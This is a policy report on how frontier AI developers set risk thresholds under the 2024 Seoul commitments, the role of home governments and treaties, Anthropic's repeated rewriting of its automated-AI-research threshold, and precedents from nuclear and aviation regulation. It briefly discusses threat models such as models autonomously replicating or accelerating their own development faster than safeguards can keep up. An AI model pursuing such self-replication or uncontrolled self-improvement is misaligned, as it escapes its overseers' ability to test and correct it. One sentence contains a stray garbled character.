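# The role of home governments in setting AI risk thresholds, and the alignment of thresholds with international agreements

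## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the terms they use

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by companies that build the most capable AI systems. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. Each company promised to publish a *safety framework* before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a document in which a developer states its thresholds (the points at which the risk from a model becomes too great to accept), the tests it will run, and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The companies also agreed that each should define its thresholds with input from the government of the country where it is headquartered, and that the thresholds should align with international agreements to which that government is party. The commitments state each of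 these two provisions in a single sentence and give no procedure for carrying them out.

The official page, the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists one update, on 7 February 2025, which only added companies. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, bringing the total to twenty. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy from September 2024, contains the full wording. Its eight numbered commitments match word for word those in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the time of the summit. The UK Government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), paraphrases the commitments. It keeps the input from home governments but omits the alignment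 with international agreements. The omission may only reflect what makes a good press release, but a company would also find alignment with international agreements harder to act on than input from home governments.

### Frontier AI and home governments

In the commitments, *frontier AI* means highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do many kinds of task and that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. (A model is the trained program itself; a system is the model plus the software and tools around it.) Because the definition is relative, a model that was at the frontier in May 2024 is well behind it now. The companies promised nothing about models behind the frontier, even those that can do something dangerous. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international organisation based in Beijing, uses a similarly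 shifting definition, with no fixed figure for computing power. Its definition is broader, however, and also includes models at the frontier of one specialised field, as well as robots and teams of AI agents that run on frontier models.

A *home government* is the government of the country in which the developer has its headquarters. Eleven of the twenty companies have theirs in the United States and three in China; the others are in the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Canada and France. That makes six home governments in all. The United Kingdom, which did much of the work of getting the companies to agree, isn't one of them, unless one counts Google DeepMind, the London laboratory that the press release lists beside its American owner. (AGORA's copy lists only Google.)

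A *host government* is the government of a country where a developer headquartered elsewhere offers a model, or where people use that model. Most governments host the leading models without being home to any of their developers. The commitments give a host government no role of its own, although someone could use an American or Chinese model to attack its hospitals or start an epidemic on its territory.

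### Why fix a stopping point in advance?

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, says in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds that defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks may need resources and lead time. A developer that starts thinking about them only once the model is finished has therefore started too late. The Forum adds that without thresholds, safety decisions become ad hoc.

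Competition is another reason to set and publish thresholds in advance. A company with a finished model and a rival about to launch has strong motives to find the risk acceptable. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that if one company adopts weaker triggers, the others face pressure to match it. A threshold that a company has already published is at least awkward to change.

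The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of possible practices published before the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, warns that a high-risk model can also do harm before release if it leaks or someone steals it. It therefore suggests buffer thresholds, set deliberately low so that a developer has safeguards in place before training takes a model past the threshold of real concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls arrangements of this kind *if-then commitments*. The developer specifies in advance a capability and the step it will take if a model reaches it.

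### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood of a given amount of harm, for example per year. Aviation regulators use them, in the form of a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. For AI, a developer might rule (the figures here are invented) that a model must not add more than $30 million a year to the world's expected losses from some type of cyberattack. Expected loss folds likelihood and amount into one number, and Anterola and colleagues set out the arithmetic. For each route of attack,

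$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm from one success. The model's contribution is the value of *E[H]* with the model in the world, minus the value without it.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $2 million, for a total loss of $20 million a year. A company then puts a model online for anyone to use, attempts rise to 1,500 and the success rate to 2%, and the yearly loss becomes $60 million. The model has added $40 million, which is over the limit. If the company sold access only to vetted customers and this halved the added harm to $20 million, the same model would be under the threshold. If the company instead published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone could copy them and strip the safeguards, and the added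 harm might well exceed $40 million.

A *mitigation* is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm, such as vetting customers, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or guarding the weights against theft. Insurance isn't a mitigation under the definition that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes from safety standards, because it moves the cost of the harm without reducing the harm. The $20 million that remains after vetting is the *residual risk*.

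Risk thresholds depend on inputs that nobody knows. Frontier AI has very little accident data, whereas aviation has decades of it. Anterola and colleagues call their values for cyberattacks illustrative, and they found too little evidence on biological weapons to support any number.

Most companies use a *capability threshold*, a limit stated as something a model can do. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one on which developers broadly agree. A model reaches it when it could significantly help non-experts create biological threats, compared with the other resources open to them. A developer can test for a capability like this, but the test can't show how much harm would follow, because that depends on who gets the model and under what safeguards.

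A *compute threshold* is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two standard examples. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Operations are easy to count, and models trained with more of them have tended to be more capable. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so the Frontier Model Forum would use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

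The companies that made the Seoul commitments left themselves free to choose what to base their thresholds on. A note to the commitments allows thresholds based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors.

### Commitment II, phrase by phrase

In the second of the eight commitments, the companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised to assess whether a model has breached a threshold and to monitor how close it is to doing so. Under this wording, a model capable of severe harm may still be acceptable if the company's mitigations are good enough. The commitment sets no minimum standard for where to put the thresholds. The post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* says that the placing of the thresholds and the sufficiency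 of the mitigations are crucial but hard to write commitments about.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies should define thresholds with "input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". The companies said that they *will* set thresholds, but only that they *should* take this input. Home governments are one example of a trusted actor, so a company that consulted only a university could claim to have met the wording. The commitments also don't specify who decides when a government's input is appropriate. Since only the companies are making promises, the natural reading is that each company decides for itself.

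Input also does not amount to consent, because the commitments provide no way for a government to refuse a threshold it finds too lax or to insist on a different one. A government could still do either under its own laws, if any apply. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, but no home government promised in them to give input, so a company might ask for advice and get none.

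Thresholds should also "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". This is an odd thing for a company to promise, because treaties of this kind bind states rather than companies. A *party* to a treaty is a state that has consented to be bound by it and for which it is in force. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty is usually not yet a party, and endorsing a summit declaration doesn't make a government party to anything. A treaty affects companies when a state that is party to it writes the treaty's obligations into domestic law, which the companies must then obey.

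The Seoul commitments are not legally binding. A company that ignores them may damage its reputation, but regulators and courts cannot enforce them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the UK Government's press release and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

The companies did not say which agreements they considered "relevant". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) places the Seoul commitments, and a parallel statement by 27 nations and the EU, in a tradition that includes the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, all of which treat some risks as unmanageable and prohibit them. These weapons treaties are the obvious candidates, but if they are the relevant agreements, a company's obligations depend on where it is based.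 France and Canada are parties to the landmine ban, while the United States, China and South Korea never joined. A landmine treaty probably has little bearing on a language model, but obligations would differ in the same way under any future AI agreement that only some home governments joined. It is even harder to say what it would take for a threshold to align with a treaty whose drafters did not have AI in mind.

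Commitment II ends by requiring companies to explain how they decided on their thresholds and to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. The examples are useful because a理 phrase like "severe biological risk" can be read in many ways, and an example shows what the company means by it. The explanation is a good place for a company to report what its home government advised and whether it took the advice, although the commitments don't require this.

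### The other commitments that involve governments

Under commitment I, on assessing risk, companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including tests by their home governments and by other bodies those governments choose. Choosing these bodies is the only decision in the text that clearly belongs to a government.

Under commitments III and IV, a company says how it will find and apply mitigations. If a model reaches a threshold, the company goes ahead only if, by its own assessment, the residual risk would stay below that threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, it promises, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments don't seem to account for the fact that residual risk can be below a risk threshold but not, strictly, below a capability threshold, because refusal training and customer vetting leave the underlying capability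 largely unchanged. A company with capability thresholds must therefore also judge whether its safeguards are good enough, but commitment II calls for government input only on the thresholds.

In commitment VII, the companies promised to be open with the public about how they implement these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They should still share more detailed information with trusted actors, including home governments or a body those governments appoint, again "as appropriate". A home government may therefore see evidence that a host government does not. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, combined this promise with the one in commitment I to assess risks before and during training, and asked what developers should share at that early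 stage and with whom.

Under Commitment VIII, companies commit to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company could satisfy this by stating that no government takes part.

### Who checks?

The notes to the commitments end with a requirement: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Under commitment II, the company makes that assessment. Seven months earlier, the UK Government's *Emerging processes* had been more exacting. It suggested that developers tie thresholds to specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. It also suggested that developers inform the relevant government authorities when a model meets a threshold, and again before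 they deploy it. The Seoul text includes neither idea in that form.

*Verification*, or checking that another actor has kept a commitment, is therefore limited. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, which outsiders can compare with what the companies do. But companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, and Anterola and colleagues found that this makes it difficult for a third party to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. A home government could judge this better than most if the company thought it appropriate to share the non-public information described in commitment VII.

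The British officials who had helped launch the commitments knew that much remained unsettled. The AI Security Institute's call for papers for a November 2024 conference, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), included questions about how to validate thresholds and what companies should share only with governments, as well as the more basic question "Who should set thresholds and why?" Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 166 experts about thresholds that same autumn, likewise wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

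## What the companies that signed did with their thresholds

### The signatories by home government

Nine of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments have their headquarters in the United States. The table groups all sixteen, plus the four companies that joined by February 2025, by home government and shows how many in each group had published a safety framework by December 2025. AGORA's copy of the commitments lists the original sixteen. The counts are based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

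| Home government | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia | 9 of 11 |
| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax | 0 of 3 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | none | 1 of 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | none | 1 of 2 |
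| Canada | Cohere | none | 1 of 1 |
| France | Mistral AI | none | 0 of 1 |

This makes the provision on home governments depend mostly on the United States. The US government could advise on nine of the twelve published frameworks, and if it chose not to, those nine would get no advice from a home government. Canada's government has one company to advise, and Britain's has none.

As of December 2025, none of the Chinese or French companies that signed had published thresholds for their home governments to give input on. The French case is odder, because France hosted the summit that was the companies' deadline for publishing.

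Of the eight companies without a framework, IBM had published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks, which seems fair. In Samsung's case, a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to be frontier AI as the commitments define it.

The number of frameworks also stopped growing. METR counted twelve in March 2025, a month after the deadline, and twelve again in December. 01.AI and MiniMax had a reasonable excuse for missing the deadline, since the UK Government added them to the list only days before the summit opened, but that excuse was weaker ten months later.

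### What the twelve frameworks contain

Nine of the twelve companies use capability thresholds, according to METR's December 2025 comparison; the exceptions are Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, some form of accountability, and a way to update their frameworks.

The frameworks agree less on when to stop, which the companies had promised in Seoul to do in the extreme case. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Six of the twenty signatories have both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia have them only for development, and Cohere has neither.

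METR's comparison records whether a framework contains an element but does not grade it. A vague threshold therefore counts as much as a precise one, and a high count is weak evidence that a company has kept its Seoul promises. METR's list also points readers to a Federation of American Scientists article that criticises the frameworks for underspecified risk thresholds.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) is more useful for understanding what a good threshold would involve. It was written at the University of California, Berkeley, after workshops with people from government, industry, academia and civil society. It recommends that a threshold should leave a margin of safety, that whoever sets it should measure any increase in risk against an appropriate base case, and that several kinds of stakeholder should deliberate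 over it. The paper doesn't score companies, but readers can compare the biological weapons thresholds that METR quotes with its advice.

Some companies specify the base case fairly well. OpenAI measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures against a world without generative AI. The choice of base case can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a model that anyone can download already gives a novice most of the help needed to make a known pathogen, and a company then finishes a slightly better one. The new model would be well over the threshold if measured against the tools of 2021, but under it if measured against what is on the internet today, because it adds little to that. Meta asks how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack, which leaves it unclear whether a rival's model already on the market belongs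 in the base case.

The companies' thresholds also concern people with different levels of skill. G42's threshold concerns an individual with only introductory biology experience. Microsoft's "high" level concerns a medium-skilled person, for example one with a scientific or technical education, who gets meaningful help with a known threat. A model could plausibly cross one threshold and not the other, so an agreement between governments that referred to "the biological threshold" would first have to choose one.

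Raman and colleagues also want thresholds to cover slower harms to society, such as large-scale discrimination, because they think a narrow focus on catastrophic misuse neglects harms from today's models. Cohere and Nvidia are the two companies that include discrimination among their risks, and METR lists both as having no capability thresholds. Counting capability thresholds makes them look behind the other companies, but this is partly because they are concerned about other risks.

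### Who had a say in the thresholds

Readers can check a framework against Commitment II by looking for a home government's input, a link to an international agreement, and an explanation of the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect that July, names no government as having helped to set a threshold and cites no treaty. METR reproduces the passages in which the other companies introduce their capability thresholds, and these mention no government or international agreement either. The passages are extracts from longer documents, so a company may mention one elsewhere, although one would expect to find it here.

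The table covers seven companies under four of the six home governments. Anthropic's row comes from its July 2026 policy, and the other rows come from METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Company | How it explains its thresholds | Whom it names as having a say |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A reason for most changes, in a public changelog | Its board, "in consultation with" a company trust |
| OpenAI | Capabilities that bring "a meaningful increase in risk of severe harm" | An internal safety group |
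| Google DeepMind | "the main foreseeable paths through which a model could result in severe harm" | Nobody |
| Meta | Whether AI would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Nobody |
| G42 | "An initial list of potentially hazardous AI capabilities" | Nobody |
| Naver | No capability threshold | Not applicable |
| Cohere | No capability threshold | Not applicable |

The five companies with capability thresholds explain them in varying depth, but they don't mention governments or treaties in their explanations. G42's explanation is the least detailed. OpenAI's is more detailed, because the company builds a threat model (an account of how a specific harm could come about) for each kind of risk and derives the threshold from that.

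One of the thresholds draws indirectly on a government's work. OpenAI's "critical" threshold for biology gives as an example a new agent comparable to those in the most dangerous class defined by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency created that class for its own purposes, and OpenAI used it as a reference point. This may be the easiest way for a home government to contribute to a company's thresholds, since the two don't have to meet.

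If a model could replace the rare specialists a team would need to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic also intends to work out the most worrying routes to such a weapon, write policy recommendations on detecting and responding to them, and share these with policymakers. Policymakers would learn a good deal, but only after the company had decided what counts as reaching the threshold.

Some laws still apply to Anthropic, although governments are absent from its policy. The company deals with legal requirements in separate documents and deliberately doesn't adopt any statute's definition of catastrophic risk. It also writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge developers' safety arguments, although it has few such judges for now, and that countries that regulate should harmonise their standards of evidence.

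### Testing against a threshold and setting it

A government can test a company's model without having any say in the company's threshold. The Seoul commitments treat testing and government input on thresholds separately, but the two are easy to confuse because both involve officials and company staff working together on dangerous capabilities.

Suppose a company's threshold is that a model must not "significantly help" novices to make a biological weapon. A government laboratory gives the model to a group of students, sets them a harmless task that needs similar skills, and finds that 20% succeed, compared with 10% of students without the model. If only the company may decide whether that increase counts as significant help, the government has supplied a measurement but the company still controls the threshold. If officials had agreed with the company beforehand that any doubling counts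 as significant, they would have helped to set the threshold.

Outside reviewers who don't work for a government face the same gap. In November 2026, METR judged whether Anthropic had crossed one of its thresholds, using a definition that Anthropic had rewritten four months earlier.

### One threshold through nine versions

That threshold concerns AI systems that speed up AI research, which could lead models to improve faster than anyone can test them or prepare safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. It can change the policy without outside agreement. The chief executive and a designated staff member propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

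The first version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for *autonomous replication*, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic changed this threshold to a checkpoint that would only prompt further testing, because it no longer thought the capability, at the level it had chosen, called for stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for systems that can significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split that new threshold into two levels, one for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher and another for a dramatic acceleration in the growth of AI systems.

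On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The threshold now concerned AI compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

Readers pointed out that this could mean two different things. It could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast, or that researchers become twice as productive. In April the company settled on capabilities. The difference is large, because progress compounds. The policy's own example takes a normal year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and get 3 times as much out of each unit of it. Together these give a 9-fold gain. Two such years in one would give

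$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

so the threshold requires something like an 81-fold gain in a single year. Researchers could double their output and still fall far short of that, since doubling the work that goes in doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic's website described the April edits as not significantly changing the substance of the policy. The changelog inside the policy is a little franker and concedes "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

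In July, Anthropic ruled out another reading of the threshold in version 3.4. Suppose AI progress was about to slow from a 9-fold to a 3-fold gain per year because the easy improvements had run out, and AI tools kept it at 9-fold. AI would have doubled the pace compared with progress without it, since two 3-fold years make a 9-fold gain, but the laboratory would be moving no faster than before. This does not meet the threshold under version 3.4, which requires the pace to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. The choice is defensible if the aim is to catch runaway acceleration, as the company says it is, but it makes the threshold harder to reach than the rejected reading would have.

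METR assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after that change took effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR, which had seen the private version, calculated that the report's own numbers implied 1.97. In terms of the policy's example, that is a gain of about 76-fold in a year, against a threshold of 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold, but with a margin this small it's hard to see how anybody could be sure.

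On 10 November Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus, filed with the US securities regulator ahead of a share sale, that the threshold had been met. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on anything it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, so a US government agency was among the first to receive the news, though its job is to protect investors. Outsiders can't check the finding because Anthropic has not published some of the forecasts behind it.

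Anthropic rewrote the definition of its threshold in April and again in July, and in November said it had crossed the threshold anyway. This counts against the most cynical view of self-set thresholds, that a company will always raise them to keep its own models below. But Anthropic still chose the definition, the evidence and the timing itself.

Anthropic had also changed what crossing a threshold requires, dropping the general duty to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Under version 3.4, reaching the research threshold commits it to a set of projects, such as ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its AI development that other AI systems search for signs of trouble. It must also get an outside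 review of any heavily redacted risk report on such models.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that, twenty days after the filing, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. Anthropic had written into its policy in April that it could be more cautious than the policy required. It can also end a pause of this kind when it likes.

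### Why the companies revise

The Seoul commitments allow a company to change its approach as the science develops if it gives its reasons publicly. Anthropic has given more reasons than most companies, and they fall into two groups that are in tension with each other.

In the post that introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests on biology, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it had no clear proof to show governments and rival companies that everyone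 should now act.

Anthropic also gave reasons that were external to the company. It wrote that government action on AI safety had moved slowly, that the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that the safeguards it had sketched for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited an estimate from RAND, a research organisation, that the strongest level of protection for model weights is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The lack of home government support undermined the original plan, which had assumed that governments would be ready to help by the time models became this capable.

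Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. In version 3.0 it therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it won't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. In version 3.4 it promises to delay development or deployment as needed if it is clearly ahead of its rivals, or if it has strong evidence that all of its serious rivals have good safety measures that it has yet to match. The promise doesn't cover a close race against careless rivals. Anthropic acknowledged that such a situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

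Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was no longer committing to hold back potentially unsafe models if someone else releases one first. He asked why anyone else should make that commitment if Anthropic can't. In other words, a promise to stop is most useful when rivals can count on it, and a company that makes its promise depend on theirs gives them a reason to do the same. Anthropic's worry about being the only one to stop is also reasonable, and argument can't settle the disagreement because it depends on how rivals would respond.

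The change is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to stop in the extreme case, with no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could reply that this promise applies only to risks it has called intolerable, and that its current policy weighs risks against benefits without calling any level of risk intolerable. But in commitment II, the companies agreed to set a level at which they would consider risks intolerable.

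### Did nine of twelve companies move the goalposts?

According to a September 2026 picture caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the twelve leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competitive pressure grew. The caption does not name the companies.

The first half of the caption matches METR's December 2025 count exactly, with nine of twelve published frameworks containing capability thresholds. The second half is much harder to support. METR's list gives a date of last update for only four frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It shows no revision for the other five frameworks with capability thresholds, those of Amazon, G42, Magic, Meta and Microsoft. The caption is true only if all five companies changed their thresholds in the nine months before it appeared. They may have,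 but METR's count is no evidence that they did.

Updating a threshold doesn't necessarily weaken it. For example, Anthropic has published both wordings of its second threshold for biological weapons. In 2025 it covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. By July 2026 it covered models that could substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, for a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. The new wording includes groups smaller than states but requires a more capable model, so it's not obvious which is stricter. The range of weapons covered clearly narrowed, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 2025 to only chemical and biological weapons in 2026.

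The caption's explanation fits Anthropic only in part. The company blamed competition for weakening its promises about what it will do once a model reaches a threshold. But it said it reworded the research threshold because the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", which is plausible given that it was rewritten twice in four months.

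## How governments set tolerable risk in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators, rather than reactor operators or aircraft makers, decide how much danger to the public is too much, and they set public numerical thresholds decades ago. Both industries also work under treaties that most of the relevant governments have joined. They therefore show how a home government can set a risk threshold and how that threshold can align with an international agreement.

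### The American safety goals of 1986

In 1954 Congress required American reactors to give the public "adequate protection" and left the regulator to define the term. For two decades the regulator relied on cautious engineering assumptions and did not quantify the remaining risk, partly because no method for calculating it existed until 1975. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be.

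According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, an advisory committee drafted the first trial numerical safety goals in 1980, using coal power as the benchmark. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the committee proposed that a nuclear plant with the same output should cause at most 10 cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than 2. The NRC then published its own proposal and took comments from industry and the public. It spent two years comparing revised goals with its past decisions and adopted a final version in August 1986.

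The final version has two numerical objectives. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents killed 1 person in 2,000 each year, for example, the risk from a reactor accident should be no more than 1 in 2 million a year. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

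Engineers can't easily check whether a reactor keeps its neighbours' risk of death low enough, because that risk depends on the wind and on how fast people evacuate. NRC staff therefore used the frequency of two events inside the plant. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactivity before neighbours can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 years. Under the illustrative figures above, a reactor that meets the second limit also meets the objective for prompt deaths if such a release would kill no more than 1 in 20 of the people within a mile.

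One attempt at this kind of translation failed. The NRC also wanted any "large release" to happen less than once in a million years, and its staff spent several years trying to define "large". They abandoned the effort in 1993 after concluding that every workable definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to serve.

A plant gets its licence by complying with ordinary regulations, not by meeting these numerical goals. The NRC's commissioners wrote in 1990 that estimates of accident risk were still too uncertain to be the basis for licensing. The NRC instead uses the goals to judge whether its regulations are strict enough and whether a new requirement would improve safety enough to justify imposing it on existing plants. The 1983 version of the goals left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material, because the NRC saw no basis for measuring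 those risks. That omission is an awkward precedent for AI, because much of the harm that developers' thresholds cover would be deliberate.

### The British limits

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses a pair of levels for each risk. Above the upper one the risk is unacceptable, and below the lower one ONR stops asking for improvements. These are the yearly chances of death in the draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026):

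| Risk | Unacceptable above | No further attention below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, from all causes at work | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| An accident at the site that kills 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Operators have a legal duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, which in practice means reducing them until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The table has no legal status. A plant above the upper level may keep running for a time if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan for the longer term. Otherwise ONR considers shutting it down.

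Britain's figures for tolerable risk came out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the safety regulator publish its thinking on risk, and ONR traces the original 1988 paper on tolerable risk to that recommendation. There is now renewed dispute over which part of the state should be responsible for the figures. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argued that the government, not individual regulators, must define the national standard for tolerable risk. In March 2026 a minister told the UK Parliament that an independent panel would review how the framework works in practice. The panel was due to report by June, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, but ONR (2026) was still waiting for its findings in late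 July.

ONR's July draft also relaxes some of the lower levels. ONR would stop asking for improvements once the yearly dose to a person outside the site fell below 0.1 millisieverts, up from 0.02. Governments therefore change their thresholds too, but ONR put the old and new values side by side in a table, gave its reasons, and took comments from anyone for more than seven weeks before finalising the change. Anthropic also publishes reasons for its changes, but it decides on them without outside agreement.

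British planning policy includes one strict pass-or-fail limit for nuclear reactors. *Too Close To Home* (2026), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes it as a cap on the population around a proposed reactor, equivalent to 5,000 people per square kilometre in any 30-degree slice of the surrounding area. The calculation is complicated, but it starts from a count of residents, and two people who do it correctly will get the same answer, whereas two competent estimates of meltdown risk can differ. For the same reason, a law can set a strict threshold for computing power more easily than for risk.

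### Peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, contains no numerical limits. It obliges each party to have a regulator and a licensing system, carry out proper safety assessments, and report on all of these. The other parties can't penalise a government with a poor record, but they can embarrass it when they review its report. They read the report, send questions, and discuss it at a meeting held at least every three years.

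The reporting government relies heavily on the organisations it is reporting on. ONR wrote *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026) on behalf of DESNZ, the energy ministry, with contributions from EDF's nuclear business and the companies building Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C. Their involvement makes sense because they know the plants best, but it leaves the foreign reviewers as the main outside check.

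National rules align with international ones mostly in their wording, and each government sets its own numerical risk thresholds. ONR checked its draft against the standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body. It uses "must" for the few principles that closely reflect legal and international obligations, and "should" for nearly everything else. An AI company could similarly mark which parts of its safety framework come from a treaty, but only if a treaty contained relevant obligations.

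### One catastrophic fault in a billion flight hours

For large aircraft, a fault that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take this figure from guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 1988. European regulators use the same figure, and their guidance explains where it came from. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic faults and gave each an equal share:

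$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The guidance states openly that the figure of 100 is arbitrary. A widely respected safety number in engineering is therefore based partly on accident statistics and partly on a convenient assumption. It has still been useful because every manufacturer has to design to it.

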